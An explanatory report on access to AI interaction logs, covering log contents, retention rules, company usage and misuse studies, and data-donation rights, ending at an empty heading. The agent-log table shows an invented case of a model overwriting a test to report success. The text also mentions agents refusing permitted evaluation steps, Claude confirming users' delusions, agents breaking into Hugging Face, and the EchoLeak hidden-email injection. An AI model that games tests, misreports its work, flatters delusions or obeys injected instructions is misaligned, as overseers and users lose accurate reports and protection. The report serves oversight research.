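# Legal rights of access to AI interaction logs for researchers and investigators

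## What AI interaction logs contain and who holds them

An AI interaction log is the stored record of an exchange with an AI model. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, its maker, OpenAI, keeps the question, the answer and data about both. AI companies keep similar records when they run models in training or tests. Their staff and software review these logs to catch abuse and fix faults. Outsiders who want to read them usually need the company's consent.

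The outsiders who ask are after different things:

- A researcher wants many exchanges from many people, to learn how common a kind of harm is and how it comes about.
- A regulator wants the records that show whether a company has obeyed the law.
- An incident investigator wants everything that one system took in and did over a few hours or days, in order to find the cause.
- Police want to know what a particular suspect or victim typed, and when.
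- A litigant wants evidence for a claim or a defence, which may mean one person's chats or a large sample of everybody's.
- A user wants a copy of their own history, to keep, to move to another service or to give away.

### What a log records

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates. These records include the model's inputs and outputs, what passes between the model and its tools, and metadata such as the time of the exchange. The two records below are invented. In the first, a person asks a chatbot to write an email. In the second, a company tests an agent, a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

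| Field | Chatbot exchange | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Be helpful and polite. | Repair the code. Do not change the tests. |
| Message | Write a firm email to a client who owes me £900. | Make all 40 tests in this folder pass. |
| Chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) | A reminder with a deadline will do. No threats. | Test 31 cannot pass as written. If I rewrite it, the total will read 40. |
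| Tool calls | None | Open test 31; overwrite test 31; run all tests |
| Tool output | None | 40 passed, 0 failed |
| Answer | A draft email of 110 words | All 40 tests now pass. |
| Metadata | Account 58213; 4 May 2026, 21:14; model version; phone app, Leeds; user asked for a second draft | Run 212; 4 May 2026, 02:10 to 05:48; unreleased model; score: pass |
| Safety flags | Fraud score 0.07, below the alert level; no refusal | Tampering monitor: alert |

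An agent that cheats on a task can appear to have succeeded if you see only its answer and score. The evidence of cheating is in its chain of thought and tool calls. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a real case in which an OpenAI agent wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it planned to skip the tests. The paper also warns that such text does not always match the process that produced the model's action, so an investigator has to check it against the tool calls.

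The chatbot record has a different weakness, because its text is complete but the user's purpose is still unclear. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, notes that a request for an email about an unpaid bill could come from a scammer or from someone with a legitimate reason to send one. Metadata can help, since forty such emails to forty different names from one account in an hour would look suspicious. Nicholas lists timestamps, session identifiers, error logs, refusals and usage policy violations among the useful fields, along with user actions such as regenerating an answer. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, gives a broader list that includes uploaded files, voice recordings, IP addresses, rough location and the facts a chatbot "remembers" about its user. The same fields make users easier to identify, which is why Nicholas left data about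 users out of his study.

Companies differ in what they say they record. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "model thinking steps" among the data Google collects. Other firms' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI's documentation for the API describes monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of abuse.

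Agent logs can also be very large. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents made 400 attempts at hacking exercises, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (roughly, word fragments). The scores were oddly low. The team read some of the transcripts and found that agents had refused to take key steps, calling them too dangerous. A keyword search missed many of these refusals because their wording varied so much. Anyone who obtains logs on this scale therefore needs software to analyze them, usually another AI model, and needs to check that model's output.

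### Usage logs and internal run logs

The chatbot exchange in the table is a usage log, which records a customer's interactions with a model. The agent run is an internal run log because the company set the task and no customer took part.

Research on misuse, meaning people using a model to do harm, mostly needs usage logs because the people concerned are customers. It often needs a series of logs from the same person. Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI, described one such series to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight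 variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A researcher with a random sample of single exchanges, stripped of account numbers, would probably miss both patterns.

Incidents with agents can leave no trace in usage logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The evidence was in internal run logs. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another.

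The division is not perfect, since agents also fail while customers are using them. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described what could happen but did not explain why the model complied. Ezell and colleagues write that to explain this, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. All of these except the history of changes would come from a usage log.

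Even a full log may not be enough to explain a failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked that outside investigators also be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Who holds which part

Many people use a model inside another firm's product. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, notes that Claude runs inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. The firm that builds a model is its developer, and the firm that puts the model into a product is the deployer.

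Suppose a travel agency builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's API. The agency knows the customer's name and past trips, and may keep its own copy of each conversation. OpenAI keeps the prompts and responses under the agency's account for a limited time. If the assistant uses an airline's booking service, the airline has a record of that request, and OpenAI's documentation says data sent to outside services is subject to those services' retention policies. Which of these logs an investigator gets matters because, according to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the deployer's may be better for seeing how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's for seeing the tool's own effects.

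Cloud companies can also hold logs. When a business uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to Anthropic. Anybody can download and run open-weight models, so there may be no central company that could keep a log. Nicholas raises this difficulty, using Llama and Mistral as examples.

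*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among the field's unsolved questions which of these firms should answer a request for access. A developer that hands over its logs may reveal how a deployer built its product, including trade secrets. But the developer can see a pattern of abuse across many products, which no single deployer can. The deployer knows the context and can identify the user, but a researcher would have to approach deployers one by one, and some would have kept no logs. Ezell and colleagues address their record-keeping advice to both developers and deployers, which is sensible for investigating a single incident but leaves open whom a researcher should ask for a broad sample.

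### How long the records last

Retention is the time a company keeps a log before deleting it. The periods in the table are those in the companies' own policies in late 2026. For consumer services they come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice; for the APIs, from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

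| Service | Ordinary records | Temporary chats | What lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats with a security or legal reason to keep them |
| Claude, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Not for training | Chats shared for training, without direct identifiers: up to 5 years. Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Safety scores: up to 7 years |
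| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | 72 hours | Chats that human reviewers have seen: up to 3 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | None offered | Records needed by law or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | None offered | Records needed by law or to enforce the usage policy |

Under these exceptions, Anthropic can keep a Claude chat for two years if its automated systems flagged it, but it deletes unflagged API exchanges within 30 days, even harmful ones. An investigator who arrives three months later will therefore find mainly flagged cases, unless the deployer kept a copy. Courts can override deletion schedules, as when a 2025 court order led OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

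Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible where such a contract applies, and suggest strict limits on who can have one. (Short retention can also suit a company that would rather not face questions.)

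In 2026 the two leading sellers of zero-retention contracts adopted different policies. Since 9 June Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for the class of models that includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even for customers with zero-retention terms. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it called this "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and argued that it could not otherwise detect attacks spread over many requests. By default its staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of reviewers can open it in controlled cases, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

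OpenAI took the other course on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related exchanges and report to OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected abuse. The company has reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, and to have people read flagged content in cases of severe risk. Outside those cases, an outsider who asked OpenAI about one of these customers would find an alert but not the conversation that triggered it, and would have to ask the customer for the text.

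### The "use case information gap"

Researchers can start studying social media without anyone's permission because much of what users do there is public. Nicholas gives the example of children eating laundry detergent pods, a craze linked to TikTok. Researchers and journalists could see the craze and warn people, and local health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something as dangerous, only the user and the company could read the conversation. Christakis compared five consumer chatbots and found that every provider reserves the right to have humans read conversations. Outsiders can put their own questions to a model to learn what it can answer, but this doesn't show them what the public asks.

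In August 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, published Nicholas's paper, the first full statement of the problem. He called the problem the "use case information gap", meaning that policymakers were writing rules for AI with no data on how people used it. In one of his examples, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions after testers found that chatbots gave wrong information about voting. People outside Google could not judge whether that did more good than harm because they did not know how many people had been asking or what they asked.

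Nicholas acknowledged that companies have reasons to keep logs secret. Users confide medical and sexual matters to chatbots, and employees paste in confidential business data. Competitors can also exploit logs. Berkeley researchers spent about $300 turning Meta's Llama model into a rival chatbot by training it further on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Nicholas thought these risks were manageable and proposed, among other things, that companies help users donate their chats to research. His account covers only consumer chatbots, not business services or internal run logs.

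When Nicholas wrote, no major AI company had publicly given outside researchers chat logs or published meaningful figures on usage, and of the five chatbots he checked, only ChatGPT let users download their conversations. Some of that is out of date. Google now lets Gemini users export their data and import chats from other AI services. Anthropic's *Data Handling & Retention* pages explain Clio, the company's tool for studying patterns of use. The European Union has brought ChatGPT under the stricter tier of its Digital Services Act, which includes a route to data for researchers. Lemoine examines the consequences in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of internal runs, a kind of record Nicholas had not asked for. OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates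 they could examine, and could remove non-public information from what they published.

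## What companies have learned from their own logs

AI companies can search their own usage logs whenever they like, and since early 2024 they have published some of what they found. Their studies are a good guide to what outside researchers could learn from the same records, and the gaps in those studies show what outsiders would want to check.

### Clio, Anthropic's tool for reading logs

Much of this work follows the pattern of Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A language model reads users' conversations, and Anthropic's analysts see only descriptions of what large groups of them have in common. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out the process, which has four main steps:

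1. Summarise each conversation. Claude answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. A long exchange about a quarrel with a named landlord might become "help writing to a landlord about repairs".
2. Group the summaries. Software turns each summary into a string of numbers that represents its meaning and puts summaries with similar numbers together. Claude then gives each group a title and a short description.
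3. Drop the small groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which presents an attack for extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off.
4. Audit for private details. A model scores each description from 1 (it contains names, places or the like) to 5 (only general details), and Clio removes the descriptions that fail.

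Analysts see the surviving groups on a map and can colour it by measures such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. When they checked its output on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. They then ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude's consumer service. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at more than 10%. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to concern elder care than those in other languages.

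When Anthropic looks for abuse, it skips Clio's usual size cut-off and final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Used this way, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and staff recognised a coordinated operation only when they looked at the accounts together. They then banned the accounts. Clio also found people reselling access to Claude without permission.

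This matters for outside access because a company that wants to share such results safely will share the private version. The resellers used only "several accounts", so a minimum number of accounts per group might have hidden them. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

They also used the tool to test Anthropic's safety classifiers. A Claude model scored each conversation in a random sample for how concerning it was, and the team looked for groups where these scores differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly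 flagged conversations about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

The company was unusually frank in publishing these figures. However, the team treated the Claude model's score as correct, so the comparison would miss any kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers overlook. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

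### Everyday use, crises and delusions

OpenAI's largest published study of usage is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025). The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. One program removed personal details, and a language model sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Nobody on the research team read any of the messages. To study users' jobs and education, the team worked through an outside data partner that released figures only for groups of at least 100 people.

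By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An earlier estimate, based on posts on sites such as Reddit, had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. People who write online about their chatbot are probably not typical users, and logs can correct estimates based on their posts.

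The same study is almost useless for measuring misuse. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of having their chats used for training. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they leave out fraudsters whose accounts OpenAI had banned and any incriminating conversations that users had deleted.

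A month later OpenAI published estimates for a much more sensitive subject. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains these figures:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, if 800 million use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a wider definition, including implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
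| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the weekly user count its chief executive had recently given, according to a blog post by Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Some people fall into more than one row. OpenAI called the percentages initial estimates and warned that small changes in method could change them a lot. It gave no sample size or margin of error with them.

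OpenAI also estimated that a model update had cut undesirable answers in these areas by 65% to 80%. It used its own definitions of a good answer. The clinicians who rated test answers for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a different panel could have reached a different figure.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined what Claude itself did in such conversations. It used Clio to look for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Disempowerment here means that a user comes away with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that go against the user's own values. A smaller model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a scale from none to severe.

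Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In 0.048% (95% range 0.045% to 0.052%), the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), the user had done something at Claude's prompting, typically sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it. The researchers think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so.

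One group of users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users treated each answer as proof and came back with a more elaborate story.

Sharma and colleagues treat this behaviour as a failure, though it is debatable whether it counts as misalignment, since the users had asked for agreement and gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a thumbs-up more often than usual. Those ratings suggest a cause. Companies train models partly on what people say they like, so a model can learn to agree with people when it should not. A researcher with only test prompts could show that Claude was capable of this, but would need real conversations to show that it happened, how often, and that users rewarded it.

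### How many conversations a researcher needs

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 200 cases on average. The count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). The 95% range would be about 172 to 228, which is precise enough for most purposes.

In a sample of 5,000, a researcher should expect 0.05 cases and has about a 5% chance of seeing even one. A researcher who finds none may wrongly report that the behaviour does not occur.

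Finding no cases still puts an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so anything more common than that would probably have shown up. For 5,000 conversations the upper limit is 0.06%, which is 60 times the true rate in this example.

| Conversations in the sample | Cases expected at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of seeing at least one | Ceiling on the rate if none appear |
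|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1.5 million | 15 | Almost certain | 1 in 500,000 |
| 20 million | 200 | Almost certain | 1 in 6.7 million |

Clio's clean privacy check on 5,000 conversations is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covered descriptions of groups of conversations, and there were far fewer groups than conversations. If the 5,000 conversations had formed 100 groups, a clean result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%.

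Real samples can be less informative than the table suggests because the arithmetic assumes that cases are independent. Abuse cases often aren't, since a single attacker may send hundreds of similar prompts. If the 200 cases came from ten accounts with 20 each, the 95% range would widen to roughly 76 to 324. A researcher can only discover this if the records show which conversations came from the same account, even if each account is identified only by a made-up number.

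False alarms are the other complication, and for rare behaviour they usually matter more than sample size. Nobody can read 20 million conversations, so a classifier has to pick out the suspicious ones. If it catches all 200 real cases but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it will produce about 20,000 false alarms, and 99% of what it flags will be harmless. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote to its crisis estimates, comparing them to tests for a rare disease. Unless somebody reads a sample of the flagged conversations to find out what share are real, the published rate may mostly measure the classifier's mistakes.

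The narrow ranges that Sharma and colleagues report account only for sampling error. In their tests, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. In 1.5 million conversations, they detected no case of a user adopting Claude's moral judgment and later regretting it. If the method could catch every case, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the rate at 2 in a million. But the method could catch only cases in which the user voiced the regret in the same conversation, so the true rate might be far higher.

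### Threat reports

Companies also publish case studies of people they have banned. Anthropic's most recent, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers eight months and seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One case concerns a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group had set up AI agents to check whether security software recognised its malware. When it did, the agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer recognised it. The logs showed this whole routine, but a victim who found the malware would have had no way of knowing that a model was revising it.

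OpenAI's reports have concentrated more on propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two sets of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One set produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Its operators had also uploaded their work reports for editing, including plans for keeping fake Facebook accounts active. The posts got little or no attention. Another OpenAI report, published in October, describes Russian operatives who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operatives hired local researchers who seem not to have known whom they were working for.

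These reports are valuable as warnings because they can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but they can't show how common it is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The reports also can't show whether last year's methods have gone out of use or are just no longer new enough to report.

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers concluded that attackers were becoming more numerous and more dangerous.

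The second half of that conclusion has some support, since more of the later accounts belonged to attackers using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. The first half does not follow from the data. Guru and colleagues picked these accounts from a larger number of bans because they had enough information to classify the attackers' techniques, so the total does not measure growth. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Their score is also partly based on the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, so improving the classifiers could raise the scores even if attackers did nothing new. An outsider would need the full list of bans and some of the accounts Anthropic did not ban to separate these explanations.

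### What outsiders could find out

The published studies leave a set of questions that an outsider could answer only with the right records:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Are the published rates right? | A random sample of conversations, with the company's labels |
| What do the safety filters miss? | Conversations that no filter flagged |
| Whom do the filters wrongly flag? | Flagged conversations, including those that led to bans |
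| Did harmful requests succeed? | The model's answers and refusals, as well as the prompts |
| Do abusers move between companies? | Account details from several companies, in a form that allows matching |
| Is a behaviour growing across model versions? | Samples from each version, labelled by one unchanged classifier |
| How does harm build up over weeks? | One person's conversations in order |
| Do agents misbehave when customers use them? | Tool calls and chains of thought from customers' own runs |

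Checking a published rate is the easiest of these. A researcher who read a random sample of 400 conversations flagged by a classifier could estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points. The company could also do this itself, as Anthropic did in a 2025 study that used Clio, when its staff read 100 flagged conversations and 100 random ones. An outsider could also apply a single definition to several companies' logs. OpenAI currently counts users who show signs of a crisis in a given week, while Anthropic counts conversations with a severely vulnerable user, so nobody can tell from these figures whether people in trouble are more common on ChatGPT or on Claude.

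It is much harder to learn what the filters miss. Suppose a filter catches 90% of a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations. The missed cases are then about one in a million of the unflagged conversations, and someone would have to read 3 million at random to be reasonably sure of finding one. Receiving a few thousand de-identified transcripts would not help a researcher, who would need to run a different classifier over the unflagged logs and read the conversations it picked out.

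No single company can determine whether abusers move between companies, however good its tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other firms' video models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Tamkin and colleagues list the same problem among Clio's limits, since a harmful project split across several models may look innocent in each one's logs. If a banned user opens an account with another company, the first company's figures improve, but the total amount of abuse may be unchanged.

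Detecting growth in a behaviour across model versions also takes a large sample. If the behaviour doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a million conversations with each version will yield about 10 cases and then 20, a difference that chance could just about produce. With 5 million each, the expected counts are 50 and 100, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. It is harder to tell whether the new model caused the change, because the users change as well. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They did not attribute the rise to the new models, because their data came from conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the mix of people giving ratings, or their trust in AI, may have shifted. A better test would compare similar users who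 had different versions in the same week, which requires metadata that companies hold but don't publish.

### The case for doing the work in-house

Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why so little usage data is public. Nicholas also accepted two of them, users' privacy and the risk of helping competitors. The other two are that reviewers may have to read distressing material and that there are far too many messages for people to read. A company can also act on what it finds, as Anthropic did when it banned the spam accounts, while an academic who spotted them could only have reported them.

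Privacy is the strongest of these reasons. It is a good argument against sending raw logs to universities, but a weaker one against letting outsiders choose the questions and run their own classifiers on a company's systems. The volume of messages is hardly an obstacle at $49 per 100,000 conversations. Commercial secrecy explains why a company would rather not publish what its customers use the product for, but it is less of a reason to withhold how often a safety filter fails.

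Outsiders can check some of the companies' findings, although critics say they can check none. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". But Microsoft had already published its own account of one technique in the report, an attack on hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, and Anthropic listed technical traces that other defenders can look for. Much of the propaganda in OpenAI's reports was posted publicly. Outsiders still cannot see what the attackers asked for, what the model gave them and how much difference it made, because only the logs contain that information.

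The companies also have a stake in the answers. One of the campaigns in OpenAI's June report was linked to accounts spreading claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false". It may well be right, but it was judging an accusation against itself using records that only it could see.

Outside academics have worked on some of these studies, including an economist at Harvard and two researchers with no Anthropic affiliation on the disempowerment paper. Chatterji and colleagues also made their method partly checkable. They published most of their classifier instructions and ran the classifiers on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a different chatbot, whose users had agreed to share them. Anyone can check how well the classifiers work on those conversations, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well they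 work on ChatGPT users' conversations.

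## Users' rights to their own chat logs, and donating them to research

Researchers who cannot get usage logs from an AI company can ask its users instead. Many users have a legal right to a copy of their own records, under laws that predate ChatGPT, and can choose to share that copy, which academics call data donation. This has enabled several studies of ChatGPT by people with no access to OpenAI's systems.

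### Rights of access and portability

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two ways to obtain their data. The first is the right of access in Article 15, which lets anyone ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and, if so, demand a copy. The organisation normally has a month to comply and cannot charge for a first copy.

Article 20, the right to data portability, is stricter about format. The company must supply the data in a structured, machine-readable form or, where technically feasible, send them directly to another organisation, which could be a university. But it covers only data the person has "provided", and only if the company processes them automatically under a contract or with the person's consent.

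It is unclear whether Article 20 covers a chatbot's answers, because it applies to data the user "provided" and the model wrote the answers. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities read "provided" broadly, to include data that a service records by observing its user, such as a search history, but not data that the company infers or derives from that information. The guidelines do not settle whether a chatbot's answer is part of the user's history or something the company's system derived from the user's data.

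Article 15 is a safer basis for requesting a chatbot's answers because it covers personal data from any source. That includes a diagnosis the chatbot suggests for a user's chest pain, since the suggestion is about the user, but it may not include an answer about the capital of Peru.

Companies might also object to the purpose of a request. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU held that an organisation can refuse even a first access request if it proves that the person made it only to create a claim for compensation. The man in that case had signed up for an optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. A person who requests chat logs to donate them to research does not have that purpose. In 2023 the same court held that a patient did not have to give a reason for wanting a free first copy of medical records.

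Donors' position could get worse under amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could argue that research is such a purpose. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that companies could use the change to refuse, delay or charge for requests. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

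The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a stronger right, but it binds fewer companies. Article 6(9) requires "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the Commission, to give users free, continuous and real-time access to their data. Users can also authorise a third party to receive the data, so a researcher could in principle follow a volunteer's chats as they happen. The duty covers data "generated through the activity of the end user" as well as data the user provided, which makes it easier to argue that it includes the chatbot's answers.

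In 2023 and 2024 the Commission designated seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. The duty applies service by service, so designating Google's search engine does not by itself extend the duty to the separate Gemini app. The Act's list of services includes search engines and virtual assistants but does not mention chatbots.

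The United States has no general federal right of this kind. The closest equivalent is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents request the specific personal information that larger businesses hold about them. The business must supply what it "obtained from the consumer" in a portable format where feasible. Virginia's law refers to data that the consumer "previously provided". It is unclear whether either phrase covers a model's answers.

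### One donation from start to finish

Suppose a ChatGPT user in Lagos sees a paid task on Clickworker, a website for small online jobs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, recruited 1,252 people through that site. (Their paper shares the first half of its title with OpenAI's own study.) A donation to their project went roughly like this:

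1. Request the export. The user opens ChatGPT's settings, chooses Data Controls and clicks Export Data. These are the instructions that *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of chatbots' environmental costs, gave its participants.
2. Receive the file. OpenAI emails a link to a compressed folder. The chats are in a file called conversations.json.
3. Strip out personal details. A program on the study's website removes names, email addresses and other direct identifiers. It runs in the user's browser, before anything leaves her computer.
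4. Consent. She agrees that researchers may study her whole history, and confirms that the account is her own. The researchers promise never to publish the raw conversations and to let her withdraw.
5. Upload. The file goes to the researchers' storage, and she receives a fixed payment, set at or above the local minimum wage for the time the task should take.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) required participants to consent before they received instructions for exporting their chats. The consent form warned them that the content of those chats might still breach their confidentiality.

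The third step is the weakest. A program can delete a sister's name but will probably leave in the story of her divorce. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes descriptions of life events, workplaces and other people. It is also unclear where the cleaning took place. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same donations, describes automated de-identification "immediately upon ingestion", meaning when the files arrived. The two papers may describe two rounds of cleaning. The location matters to donors because cleaning on arrival means the researchers' server has received the names.

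The researchers released labels for each conversation, such as its topic, language and month, along with the donor's age, gender and country. They decided against publishing the text, but academics elsewhere can apply to see part of it under an agreement not to identify anyone.

Some studies avoid collecting the text of chats. Participants in *GPTFootprint* loaded their history into an online notebook, ran a program that counted their queries and reported only the totals. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that accepts histories from ChatGPT or Claude and gives donors an analysis of their own use in return.

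### What the exported files contain

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists the files that 300 donors received from OpenAI. The main file has the user's messages, ChatGPT's answers, and metadata such as the time and the model used. Other files hold links the user has shared, ratings the user gave to answers, images and documents, and the account profile, which the researchers did not collect. OpenAI includes ChatGPT's answers, so the question of whether the law requires it to do so has not held up research on ChatGPT.

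Claude has an export function in its settings, and Gemini users can get their prompts and answers through Google Takeout, Google's general download service. Exports from all three services broadly reproduce what the user could see. They are unlikely to include reasoning the company hides or the scores its safety classifiers gave each message, and they will not include chats the user has deleted.

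These gaps limit what researchers can learn from donated logs about a company's safeguards. A researcher can see that ChatGPT refused a request, but not whether the conversation also triggered an alert or whether anyone at OpenAI looked at it.

A European user could try asking a company for the safety scores under Article 15, since a score attached to someone's account is information about that person. The company would probably reply that disclosure would help abusers avoid its filters. It might also claim trade secrecy, but the Court of Justice held in a 2025 case about automated credit checks that a company making that claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

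### What volunteered logs have shown

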